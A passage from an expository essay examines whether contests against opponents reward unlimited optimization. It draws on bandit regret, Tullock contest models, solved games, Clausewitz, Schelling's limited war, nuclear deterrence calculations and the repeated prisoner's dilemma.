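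But if the robot can't tell which of several identical aisles it is in, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case correctly, however long it runs. This happens without an opponent, whereas the problem remained decidable when an adversary chose the worst floor. The result applies to tasks without a fixed end. A deadline makes the problem solvable, though still hard.

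Pure mathematics has undecidable problems too. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. Some of these equations are easy, such as *x*² + *y*² = 25, which is solved by *x* = 3 and *y* = 4. By contrast, a computer program given enough time could in principle play perfect chess on a board of any size.

### Learning which option pays

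So far the planner has known the rules and the odds. A scientist or a general often has to discover them by trying things. Theorists study this with the multi-armed bandit, named after a nickname for slot machines. A gambler has *K* arms to choose from and plays *T* rounds. In each round she pulls one arm and sees what it pays, a number between 0 and 1, but not what the other arms would have paid. Her regret is how much more she would have earned by pulling the single best arm in every round.

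Suppose there are two arms and 10⁸ rounds. Each arm pays at random around a fixed average, and the averages differ by a gap Δ of 0.1. The gambler can pull each arm *n* times and then stay with the one that has paid more. The probability that the worse arm is ahead at that point is at most e^(−*n*Δ²). To reduce it to one in 10⁸, she needs

*n* = ln *T* / Δ² = 18.4 / 0.01 ≈ 1,840 pulls of each arm.

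She loses 0.1 on average each time she pulls the worse arm, so she loses about 184 during the trial. The remaining risk of choosing wrongly adds only about 0.1, so her regret is about ln *T* / Δ. Playing ten times as many rounds would add only about 23.

She has to know the gap in advance to use this recipe. Methods that don't require this knowledge can have several times as much regret, but it still grows like log *T*. No method that works for every gap can make regret grow more slowly than that.

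If a gambler tries both arms and then commits to the one that paid more, an adversary who knows this plan could make the first arm pay 1 and the second pay 0 during the trial, then swap them. The gambler would stay with the first arm and earn nothing for nearly 10⁸ rounds, while the second arm paid 1 every time.

To protect herself, she must never settle on one arm. In every round she can draw the arm at random, with odds that favour whichever seems to have done better so far. The best methods of this kind keep her expected regret to roughly √(*KT*), up to a constant factor, whatever payoffs the adversary sets beforehand. With two arms and 10⁸ rounds,

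√(2 × 10⁸) ≈ 14,100.

This loss is about 77 times the 184 she lost when the payoffs were random with a gap of 0.1, but it is only about 0.00014 per round. So even against an adversary she does nearly as well as the best single arm. That arm may do badly, because the adversary can give both arms low payoffs.

How much harder the adversary makes learning depends on the gap between the arms' average payoffs. Suppose the payoffs are random again and the gap is 0.0001. Telling the arms apart takes on the order of 1/Δ², or 10⁸, pulls, which is all she has. If she pulls the worse arm half the time, she loses 0.0001 × 50 million, or 5,000, the same order of magnitude as her loss against the adversary. She would lose less with a much larger gap, which she would detect sooner, or with a much smaller one, because each wrong pull would lose less. With the worst possible gap, then, the loss under random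 payoffs also grows as the square root of the number of pulls.

The usual proof that an adversary can force regret of about √(*KT*) uses random payoffs, with one arm better than the others on average by about √(*K*/*T*). Up to a constant factor, an adversary can't cause the gambler more regret than random payoffs can when the gap between the arms is unfavorable.

An opponent can deprive a player of the easy cases. If he wants her to lose, he won't leave her a gap of 0.1 between the options. In a scientific problem, the gap doesn't depend on how many rounds she plans to play, and a drug that cures many more patients than the old one will quickly prove better.

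### How many bits a protein takes

In 2001 the biochemists Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak published an experiment that lets us estimate how much optimization a scientific task needs. *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) reports that they made about 10¹² random proteins, each a chain of 80 amino acids attached to the RNA molecule that encoded it. They passed the mixture through a column carrying ATP, a molecule that cells use to transfer energy, kept the proteins that stuck to it, and copied them for the next round. After eight rounds, 6.2% of the proteins bound to the column, and none of these resembled any known protein. Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one in 10¹¹ random proteins of this length would have any given function.

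The amount of selection needed to find an ATP binder is therefore

log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits.

With twenty possible amino acids at each of 80 positions, there are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible proteins, and choosing one particular sequence would take about 346 bits. The task takes only 37 bits because around 10⁹³ of the sequences would work. Keefe and Szostak didn't need a theory of how proteins fold to find some of them, because the column tested a huge number of proteins at once and selected the working ones chemically.

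The estimate is uncertain. Brem points out that the proteins from the first eight rounds seemed to use their attached RNA to help bind ATP, so proteins that can bind it without RNA may be rarer. If they are ten times rarer, the task takes about 40 bits.

Meeting a higher standard also takes more optimization. The best binder, protein 18-19, needed a lot of free ATP around it to stay folded and dissolved. *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* describes a further selection for variants that still bound ATP as researchers added increasing amounts of a chemical that unfolds proteins. If, say, one binder in a thousand passed such a test, finding one would take another 10 bits.

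Whichever standard the researchers choose, it stays the same while they work, as it did for the chemist designing an enzyme.

There is no similar figure for winning at chess, because the difficulty depends on the opponent. The Elo rating system predicts results from players' past games, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. A player rated 1,800 should score about 91% of the points against an opponent rated 1,400 but only about 9% against one rated 2,200, even if she plays equally well in both matches. Beating a master takes more bits of optimization than beating a beginner, because far fewer of the ways she might play would succeed. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, no amount of skill would beat a perfect opponent. An opponent can also make the task easier by playing badly.

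### The same problem with and without an opponent

An opponent makes a problem harder if the problem is otherwise the same. In the 20-turn game, suppose that at every turn one of the ten possible replies would ruin your plan. If the replies are random, the plan has about a 12% chance of surviving all 20 turns, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. If an opponent chooses the replies and can recognize the ruinous one, the plan has no chance. A plan that works against every reply also works against random ones, but the reverse isn't true, so finding a good plan can take many more bits of selection against an opponent.

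People deciding which tasks to give an AI system usually compare different problems, though, such as playing a card game and designing a drug, and the premise doesn't help them with that. Nim is easy despite having an opponent, while the robot lost in identical aisles has no opponent but faces a problem that no algorithm can always solve. A task's difficulty depends on how long the plan has to be, how much is hidden and how rare good answers are. Both opponents and nature can affect all of these.

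An opponent more reliably changes two other things, how to judge a plan and what counts as success. A plan's average result matters less if somebody will look for its worst one. The gambler who stopped experimenting after 3,680 pulls had a method that was excellent for random payoffs but terrible against an adversary. The standard for success can also rise during the work. A laboratory that wants a protein to bind ATP can estimate beforehand how much work it will take, and is finished once it has one. But a chess player who trains until she can beat a rival rated 1,800 may find that he is rated 1,900 by the time they play.

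## Whether contests reward unlimited effort

Economists and game theorists have found two limits on how much optimization is worthwhile in a contest, though some contests have neither. One is the value of the prize, and the other is the best result that a game's rules allow. These limits often make the second premise of the argument about opponents false. That premise holds that more optimization is always worthwhile because success against an opponent is relative.

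### When only rank counts

If only rank counts, any improvement by one contestant raises the standard the others must meet. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch wrote about positional goods, whose value to their owner depends on what other people have. A university degree helps someone get a sought-after job as long as few other applicants have one. Once they all do, employers may start asking for a second degree, and everyone studies longer to compete for the same jobs. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everybody stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

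Biologists call a similar process a Red Queen race, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is. In 1973 Leigh Van Valen reported that, in the fossil record, old groups of species were as likely to die out as young ones. He proposed that each species' adaptations make life harder for its competitors, predators and prey, so all of them have to keep evolving to survive.

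The economist Robert Frank uses the antlers of bull elk as an example. Bulls fight over mates, and those with bigger antlers tend to win, so over many generations antlers grew to more than a metre across. Antlers this wide make it hard to escape wolves among trees. If every bull's antlers shrank by half, the same bulls would win their fights and wolves would catch fewer of them, but a single bull with smaller antlers would lose.

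Antlers don't evolve to be ever larger, though, because at some size the added danger from wolves outweighs the better chance of mating. Premise 2 leaves out this kind of drawback.

### A contest for a prize

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock published a simple model that includes the cost. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, applies models of this type to elections, lawsuits, lobbying and war. Each of *n* players chooses an amount of effort *x*, at a cost of *c* per unit, and one of them wins a prize worth *V*. A player's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort, as if each unit bought her one ticket in a lottery. If the other players' efforts add up to *Y*, her average profit is

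*V* · *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *cx*.

She should keep adding effort until one more unit increases her average winnings by exactly what it costs:

*V* · *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)² = *c*.

If the players are all alike, they choose the same effort, so *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*. Putting this into the equation gives

*x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/(*n*²*c*).

This is an equilibrium, which means that no player can do better by changing only her own effort.

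Suppose Ann and Bob compete for a prize of 100, and each unit of effort costs 1. Each puts in 25 units, has an even chance of winning and makes an average profit of 25. Together they spend half the value of the prize. The table shows what happens if a new tool halves the cost of effort for Ann alone or for both players.

| Who has the tool | Ann's effort | Bob's effort | Each player's spending | Ann's chance of winning | Ann's profit | Bob's profit |
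|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Only Ann | 44 | 22 | 22 | 67% | 44 | 11 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |

Ann gains a lot while she is the only one with the tool, so Bob has a strong reason to get it. Once he has it, both put in twice as much effort as they did before either had the tool, with the same spending, odds and profits. If the cost of effort halves again, they will double their effort again. Their effort can grow without limit as its cost falls, even though neither ever spends more than 25.

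Unlike players in a contest, a chemist who needs an enzyme of a fixed speed has no reason to go beyond it. If tests become half as expensive, she can run the same number and save the money, while the players would spend all the savings on more effort.

If effort means testing plans and keeping the best one, testing twice as many adds about one bit of selection. If the cost of testing a plan halved ten times, Ann and Bob would each test about a thousand times as many plans and apply about ten more bits. So premise 2 is correct that contestants will use more and more optimization as it gets cheaper, but the prize limits how much they will spend on it.

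Contests do not always reward more effort. When effort costs 1 per unit, Ann's best reply to an effort of *Y* from Bob is 10√*Y* − *Y*. If he puts in 4 units, she should put in 16, and if he puts in 25, so should she. But if he puts in 64, she should put in 16, and if he puts in 100 or more, she should put in nothing. Corchón points out that the best reply in this contest can rise or fall as the rival's effort increases. A player with high costs may also do best to stay out. If two players pay 1 per unit, a third who pays 2 or more should put in nothing.

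As more players enter a contest, each tries less hard, but their total effort rises. Two players together put in effort worth 50% of the prize, five put in 80% and ten put in 90%. Corchón also considers people who can either enter the contest or do productive work. If the prize is 100 and work would earn them 4, people keep entering until there are five contestants, each making an average profit of 4.

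### Contests that use up the whole prize

In Tullock's lottery, a player who puts in slightly more effort than her rival is only slightly more likely to win. Some contests are more decisive. Tullock's model allows for this by raising each player's effort to a power *R*, so that with two players the chance of winning is

*x*ᴿ/(*x*ᴿ + *y*ᴿ).

A player who puts in 20% more effort than her rival wins about 55% of the time if *R*, which measures how strongly effort affects the odds of winning, is 1, and about 63% if *R* is 3. In equilibrium, two equal players competing for a prize worth *V* each spend *RV*/4 if *R* is at most 2. When *R* is 2 and the prize is 100, each spends 50, so their combined spending equals the prize.

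For an *R* of 3, the same formula has each player spending 75, for a total of 150 on a prize worth 100. Tullock gave this possibility a lot of attention, since it would mean that players together spend more than the prize is worth. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, explain why it isn't an equilibrium. Each player would lose 25 on average, so either could do better by spending nothing. More generally, since a player can always spend nothing, nobody's average profit in equilibrium can be below zero. The players' profits add up to the prize minus everything they spend, so their average total spending can't exceed the prize.

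When *R* is above 2, no single amount is right for both players to spend, so they have to vary their spending at random. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), when *R* is 2 or more, the players together spend as much on average as the prize is worth.

Baye and colleagues reinterpret a 1989 experiment in which people competed for a prize of eight dollars. With an *R* of 1, participants spent 56% of the prize, close to the predicted 50%. With an *R* of 3, they spent 84%, far below the experimenters' prediction of 150% but in line with the corrected equilibrium.

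The most decisive contest is the all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder always wins and everyone pays what they bid. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) uses it to model lobbying. No pair of fixed bids is stable. If the prize is worth 100 to both Ann and Bob, and Bob bids 60, Ann can win by bidding 61. They keep outbidding each other until the bids are so close to 100 that one of them would rather bid nothing. The other can then win with a bid of 1, and the outbidding starts again.

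With two players, each should bid a random number between 0 and 100, with every number equally likely. A bid of 30 then wins the prize of 100 30% of the time, so it brings in 30 on average and exactly covers its cost. The average bid is 50, so the two players together spend 100 on average. With ten players the average bid is 10, so total spending again averages 100. Hillman and Samet show that average total spending equals the prize for any number of players from two up, unless the players dislike risk or have to make a minimum bid, in which case they spend less.

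In a single contest, the players may together spend more than the prize is worth. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* finds that this happens half the time with two players and 44% of the time with very many. Economists also use the all-pay auction to model research races, political contests and competition for promotion, according to Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), *The all-pay-auction with complete information*. Less decisive contests can be nearly as wasteful if players act one after another. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that only a few players are then needed for total spending to nearly equal the value of the prize.

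In experiments, people usually put in more effort than these models predict. One possible reason is overconfidence. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) finds that players who overestimate the effect of their effort can together spend more than the prize is worth, although when they are very overconfident and have few rivals, more overconfidence makes them try less hard. Outside the laboratory, effort often seems too low, and Tullock wondered why people spend so little on lobbying compared with what they stand to gain. Alex Dickson and colleagues suggest that both patterns arise because an extra dollar matters less to somebody who is about to win a large sum, so people compete less hard for large prizes, relative to their value, than for small ones.

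These models also assume that players want profit, but a player may instead want to finish as far ahead of her rival as possible. If Ann wins a prize of 100 instead of Bob, she gains 100 and he misses out on 100, so the gap between them changes by 200. If both players care only about this gap, each puts in 50 units in Tullock's lottery, and together they use up the whole prize instead of half. Evolution in a small population favours the same behaviour, because an animal's genes can spread if it harms its rivals more than itself. Leininger (2019) finds that the animals' total effort stays below the value of the prize if that value includes what winning takes from the others. Earlier work had claimed that evolution can lead animals to put in more than the prize is worth.

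### The value of a game

Extra effort uses almost no resources in some contests, such as a card game between two computer programs, but what it can achieve may still be limited. If two players have directly opposed interests and a finite number of possible moves, the game has a value, which is the best average result each player can guarantee whatever the other does.

For the farmer whose hostile neighbour can't see the crop, the value of the game is about 37. Always planting sorghum guarantees only 30, so its exploitability is about 7. Li and colleagues define exploitability as the gap between the value of the game and what a strategy earns against the opponent's best response. Choosing the crop at random with the right odds has an exploitability of zero. Once the farmer has found these odds, neither he nor his neighbour can change the guarantee by thinking harder.

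Computer scientists have reached this ceiling in checkers. According to *Checkers is solved* (2007), the game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions and ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta kept dozens of computers working on the proof for 18 years, according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*. His program had become much better than any human player more than a decade before the proof was finished. So the ceiling can be far above the level needed to beat every human, but no future program will beat one that plays checkers perfectly.

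Poker is harder to solve because the players hide their cards. In 2015 Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had essentially solved a two-player version with fixed bet sizes. Their computation took 4,800 processors 68 days. An opponent who knew the resulting strategy and responded perfectly would win on average less than a thousandth of a big blind per game. The big blind is a bet that one player has to make before seeing any shared cards. If it were ten dollars, a perfect opponent would win about one cent per game, so further optimization could improve the guarantee by no more than that. The computation also proved that the dealer has an advantage, so the other player loses on average even if she plays perfectly, and more effort can't change that.

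Nobody has solved chess, but the strongest programs may be getting close to perfect play. They draw so many games against each other from the normal starting position that computer tournament organizers often make them start from positions that favour one side.

A perfect strategy guarantees a good result but doesn't always win as much as possible. Suppose your opponent in rock, paper, scissors plays rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If you choose each option a third of the time, you will break even on average, however badly he plays. If you always play paper, you will win half the games and lose a quarter. But if he notices, he can beat you every time by playing scissors.

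In *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014) distinguish playing not to lose from playing to win. Their poker method compromises between the two. It assumes that, with some fixed probability, the opponent follows a model of the opponent's past play, and can otherwise do anything. The higher this probability, the more the program wins from a predictable opponent and the more it risks if the model is wrong. They found that the resulting strategies won more from weak opponents than equilibrium play did, without being easy to exploit.

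A player who has become unbeatable can still gain from further optimization if her opponents are imperfect and she cares about how much she wins. This matters more in a poker room or a financial market than in a checkers championship, where all wins count the same. Her opponents' mistakes still limit how much she can gain.

The guarantee also depends on there being only two sides with directly opposed interests. In three-player poker, two players can cooperate against the third, and an equilibrium strategy may no longer protect her. In a trade negotiation, the parties can both gain or both lose, so the best reply to one policy may do badly against another. At an equilibrium in such contests, each party still can't gain by changing its own behaviour alone, but it isn't guaranteed a particular result if others change theirs.

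### Contests without a ceiling

The prize stops limiting effort if it grows with the effort itself. Suppose that each unit of effort by Ann or Bob adds an amount *a* to a basic prize of 100. For example, two companies might compete for a market, and their advertising might also attract new customers. Because Ann's chance of winning is her share of the total effort, she gets back *a* on average for each unit she puts in. If a unit costs 1, she behaves as if it cost only 1 − *a*, and her equilibrium effort is

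*x* = 100/(4(1 − *a*)).

When *a* is 0.5, she and Bob each put in 50 units. When *a* is 0.9, each puts in 250, and when it is 0.99, each puts in 2,500. If *a* is 1 or more, there is no equilibrium because each always gains by adding more. Corchón's model rules out this case by assumption for that reason.

Winning one contest can help the winner in the next. A country that captures its neighbour's steelworks can build more tanks, and an AI company that uses its best system to develop a better one may increase its lead. The prize then includes better odds in every later contest, so it is hard to put a limit on its value.

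Players can also spend more than the prize if losing carries a large enough penalty. Suppose the loser has to pay 300 on top of the cost of her effort. Ann now has 400 at stake instead of 100, so she and Bob each put in 100 units and together spend twice what the prize is worth. Each of them loses 200 on average, but a player who put in nothing would lose 300. The argument that players never spend more than the prize fails here because doing nothing is no longer free. In *Success functions in large contests* (2024), spending also exceeds the value of the prizes once the prizes are large enough, which couldn't last if contestants could do nothing at no cost.

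If losing means elimination, a contestant may have no reason to save anything. Money and weapons are of no use to a state that no longer exists, so a government that expects to be conquered may use everything it has. An agent that cares only about winning will do the same even if losing is harmless, because it places no value on what it uses up. The AI in Arbital's example similarly uses all the energy it can reach to make sure that one car is pink. Such an agent is limited only by its resources, and it would benefit from having more.

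The value of a game limits how well a player can do against a perfect opponent only as long as the rules stay the same. A checkers player can't change the board to beat a perfect program, but a poker player who could see the other player's cards or bribe the dealer could easily beat Bowling and colleagues' strategy. In most contests outside games, people can invent new moves. When China widened its controls on rare earths in October 2025, Trump threatened to restrict software exports. A government with a perfect strategy for a war of tariffs alone would then have needed a new one.

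In many everyday contests, something limits how much effort is worth making. A sealed-bid auction for a book, a lawsuit over a fence and a lobbying campaign for a single licence all have prizes of fairly definite value, and the loser can usually walk away. In an established democracy, the winner of an election holds office for a limited time under rules that are hard to change, and the loser can run again. If the winner can rewrite the electoral law or imprison the loser, neither side can safely hold back.

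Business falls in between. Profits help a company win the next round, and a large company may be able to influence the rules by lobbying. But when a company goes bankrupt, its shareholders usually lose only what they invested, which limits how much they will risk. Either side can change the rules of a trade war, but trade wars seldom threaten a government's survival.

A war of conquest can meet every condition for unlimited effort. The winner gains land, factories and soldiers that help it win the next war, the loser may cease to exist, and often nobody can make either side keep to the rules. But many wars have more limited aims, and rivals who expect to face each other again sometimes find ways to hold back.

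## Limited aims in war, deterrence and repeated games

Few wars go on until one side has nothing left, as they would if more effort against an opponent always brought more success. Governments often fight over a strip of land and stop when they have it or when their losses are too high, and some live beside a rival for decades without fighting.

### Why real wars stop short

Carl von Clausewitz, in *On War*, makes the case for unlimited effort and then explains why it rarely happens. He was a Prussian general who had fought against Napoleon, and his widow published the book in 1832, after his death. He defines war as an act of violence meant to make an opponent do our will, and compares it to two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other. From this definition he derives three "reciprocal actions" that push both sides to an extreme:

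1. A side that uses force without reserve has the advantage over one that holds back, so neither can afford to hold back.
2. An enemy who expects his position to improve will hold out, so the only safe aim is to disarm him. He reasons in the same way about you.
3. Each side has to match its effort to the other's power to resist, which is the other's means multiplied by the strength of its will. When one side raises its effort, so does the other.

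This is premise 2 applied to war, and Clausewitz thinks the logic is sound. He calls it absurd to bring a principle of moderation into the theory of war itself. But he says this logic would describe a real war only if the war broke out with no connection to earlier events, if one blow or several simultaneous ones decided it, and if the result were final.

Real wars meet none of these conditions. The two sides usually know each other, so each can judge what the other will do from what it has done, and neither makes perfect use of everything it has. A country can't use all its strength at once, because it can't move its fortresses, rivers and whole population into the first battle, and allies may join late. People dislike extreme effort and put it off if they expect another chance. When one side does less out of weakness, the other has a sound reason to do less too, so the interaction that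 drives effort up can also bring it down. A defeated state often sees its defeat as a temporary harm that it can repair later by political means.

The political object, meaning whatever the war is for, then becomes the measure of effort. The less you demand of an enemy, the less he will resist and the less you need to prepare. You will also give up a small object more easily. Clausewitz uses this to explain why wars range from extermination down to posting an army to keep watch. He adds that the object alone doesn't determine the effort, because between two peoples who already hate each other a trifling quarrel can produce "a perfect explosion".

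In Tullock's contest, halving the prize halves the effort that Ann and Bob put in. Unlike Ann and Bob, governments at war can make the prize smaller by demanding less.

### Leaving the enemy something to lose

Premise 2 assumes that success against an opponent is relative. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) denies this for most conflicts between states. He holds that winning means gaining by the standard of one's own values rather than doing better than the adversary, and that two enemies' interests are completely opposed only in a war of extermination. He compares other wars to a strike, which doesn't succeed by ruining the employer and may succeed without taking place.

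A threat depends on this overlap of interests. If a government expects destruction whether or not it gives way, it has no reason to give way. Schelling therefore argues that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it includes an implied promise to spare him when he complies. *Arms and Influence* (1966) distinguishes using brute force to take something from the power to hurt, which is most effective when held in reserve, just as a kidnapper can bargain only while the hostage is alive.

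More military strength can make a country less safe, so more optimization doesn't always help. If a country becomes so good at surprise attack that it could disarm its enemy, the enemy may decide to strike first while it still can.

Limiting a war takes some sort of agreement, and enemies who are fighting can barely talk. Schelling tested how well people can agree without talking. He gave each participant a map and asked them to imagine commanding one of two armies and to choose a line for their troops to occupy. The armies would clash unless both commanders chose the same line. Of 45 people, 28 chose the river. Among those who chose something else, only one of the 56 possible pairings matched. The sample was small and, as he says, unscientific. He called conspicuous choices like the river focal points.

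He concluded that limits in war have to differ from the alternatives in kind, not in degree. "No gas" is simple, while "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. In the Second World War, the main powers fighting in Europe refrained from using poison gas on the battlefield without much negotiation.

The Korean War is the usual historical example. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 and soon held all of it except the area around the port of Pusan. In September an American-led United Nations force landed at Incheon, behind the North Korean army, and then crossed the 38th parallel to unite the country by force. China sent in its own troops and drove the force back. By the middle of 1951 the front had settled near the 38th parallel, where the war had begun, and it was still there when the armistice was signed in July 1953.

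Both sides in the Korean War held back in many ways. In a passage from *Arms and Influence*, quoted by the blog Isegoria in *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling writes that the United States didn't bomb China or use nuclear weapons. The other side didn't attack American bases in Japan, bomb the vital port of Pusan, or attack ships at sea except from the shore. Most of these limits were focal points in his sense. The Yalu River marked most of the border with China, the sea surrounded the rest of the peninsula, and nuclear weapons were different in kind from other weapons. When General Douglas MacArthur publicly pressed for carrying the war to China, President Truman dismissed him.

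Some of the apparent restraint may have been inability, since Chinese bombers would have had trouble getting past American fighters to reach Pusan. The limits also changed with the aims. China entered in force only after the United Nations army had crossed the 38th parallel and set out to abolish the North Korean state.

Schelling doesn't claim that tacit bargaining usually succeeds. A government may even refuse to discuss limits before a war, because its rival fears war more when it looks impossible to control.

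### How many warheads are enough

Nuclear deterrence gives a government a military goal it can reach. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, built his policy on "assured destruction". The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) defines this as a reliable ability to do unacceptable damage to an attacker even after absorbing a first strike. By the later 1960s, officials took this to mean killing 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the subject draws on *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), in which Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked on these calculations at the Pentagon, describe the standard as McNamara's judgment, accepted by the president and Congress.

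Enthoven and Smith's table gives the estimated damage for different numbers of warheads reaching their targets, each equivalent to one megaton.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

The first hundred warheads destroy more than half of Soviet industry. Going from 400 to 1,600 raises that share by one percentage point, because the large industrial cities have already been destroyed. About 200 delivered warheads meet the standard.

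Officials used such calculations to refuse weapons. In December 1963, Kermit Gordon's *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson* used an earlier version of the standard, with 30% of the population instead of 20 to 25%, to question whether the United States needed more than the 950 Minuteman missiles already approved. In 1965, according to the Department of Defense, the armed services asked for $50.5 billion for strategic forces over five years, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion.

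Some people thought far fewer weapons would do. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, believed that 232 warheads could destroy the Soviet Union. According to Brookings' *How Much Was Enough*, fewer than 15 submarines could have carried them, though planners wanted a larger fleet so that enough would survive an attack. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, argued that political leaders would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder. If he was right, even McNamara's standard was much too high.

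In *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals*, Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985) described one possible form of this policy, which is called minimum or finite deterrence. Each side would keep 2,000 warheads of 100 kilotons, a tenth of what it then had. The area a bomb can destroy grows with the two-thirds power of its yield, so each of these warheads counts as about 0.2 equivalent megatons. About half would survive a first strike, which leaves 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 equivalent megatons. By Enthoven and Smith's figures, that would just meet the Pentagon's standard if every surviving warhead reached its target.

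### How rivals move the standard

Even if the damage a government wants to be able to do stays fixed, the force it needs depends on what its rival builds. Let *D* be the number of warheads that must reach their targets, *s* the share that survives a first strike, *r* the share that works and *p* the share that gets past the enemy's defences. The number to build is

*N* = *D*/(*s* × *r* × *p*).

Suppose *D* is 400, half the force survives, 80% of it works and there are no defences. Then *N* is 400/0.4, or 1,000. If the rival builds defences that stop half the warheads, *N* rises to 2,000. If the rival also improves its missiles so that only a quarter of the force survives, *N* rises to 4,000. These shares are invented, but in 1965 the Department of Defense considered the same combination, in which the Soviet Union would build both missile defences and missiles that each carried several accurate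 warheads. It thought this unlikely, but within Soviet abilities over the next ten years.

A year or so later McNamara told Johnson, in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, that the Soviet Union had started deploying a missile defence around Moscow. In a memorandum on offensive forces from the same budget round, he proposed keeping 1,000 Minuteman missiles but putting several independently aimed warheads on 400 of them. By 1985, according to Feiveson and colleagues, each side had about 11,000 long- and intermediate-range warheads. But the two governments had stopped the growth of missile defences with a treaty in 1972. The 2,000-warhead plan relied on strengthening that treaty, because defences can stop a small force more easily.

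Counterforce targeting, which means aiming at the enemy's weapons, raises the standard much further, because a list of missile silos and airfields grows whenever the enemy builds more, while a list of cities changes slowly. While the navy was arguing for 232 missiles, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, was listing 645 airfields as targets. *US Nuclear War Plan* (2001), by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated that the American target list still had about 2,500 entries.

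Apart from any wish to win, people favour counterforce because a threat to destroy cities in reply to a limited attack may be hard to believe, and many think it immoral. Feiveson and colleagues answer that even hundreds of warheads aimed at military targets in central Europe would kill millions of civilians, so the distinction between military targets and cities would soon mean little. They concede that minimum deterrence requires a certain number of warheads, below which it would matter again who struck first.

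The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that there were about 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025, of which 9,614 were in military stockpiles. Russia had about 4,309 stockpiled warheads, the United States about 3,700, China about 600, France about 290 and Britain about 225. China's stockpile had grown by about a hundred in a year, and it had finished or nearly finished some 350 new missile silos. An American planner who wanted two warheads for each of those silos would need 700 for those silos alone.

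Governments can decide that they have enough nuclear weapons. Britain and France have relied on a few hundred warheads for decades, and the American stockpile is about an eighth of the 30,000 or so warheads it reached in the 1960s. But Britain raised the ceiling on its arsenal in 2021, and China, a large country that long kept a small nuclear force, is now expanding it quickly.

### Cooperation between rivals who will meet again

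Clausewitz's point that wars are seldom decided by a single blow has a counterpart in game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For two rival states, cooperating might mean not building a new weapon. If both cooperate, each gets *R*, and if both defect, each gets *P*. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the other gets *S*, where *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. The usual values are *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0.

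If the players meet once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both get 1 when they could have had 3. Now suppose they play repeatedly, and a payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as one now. δ is between 0 and 1, and is low if a player is impatient or the game may soon end. Suppose also that each player uses the "grim trigger" strategy, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever.

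A player who always cooperates gets

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets *T* once and *P* in every later round:

*T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if

*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the usual payoffs, the threshold for δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. If δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. If δ is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7.

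The condition becomes harder to meet as the temptation grows. If *T* is 9 instead of 5, δ has to be at least 3/4. Restraint is even harder to sustain when a surprise attack could destroy the rival, because the attack offers a large prize and ends the game, so the attacker has no punishment to fear. Restraint also breaks down if both players know which round is the last, since neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Meeting the condition only makes cooperation possible, because defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

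Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In the first tournament, 14 entries and a program that chose at random played games of 200 moves. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, with 62 entries and games of uncertain length, and tit for tat won again.

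Tit for tat can never outscore the other player in a single game, because it never defects first and never defects more often than the other player. It won Axelrod's tournaments, where programs competed for rank, by reaching good results with many different partners. Programs that tried to beat each opponent often ended up in long runs of mutual defection, so a program could rank higher by not trying to lower the other player's score.

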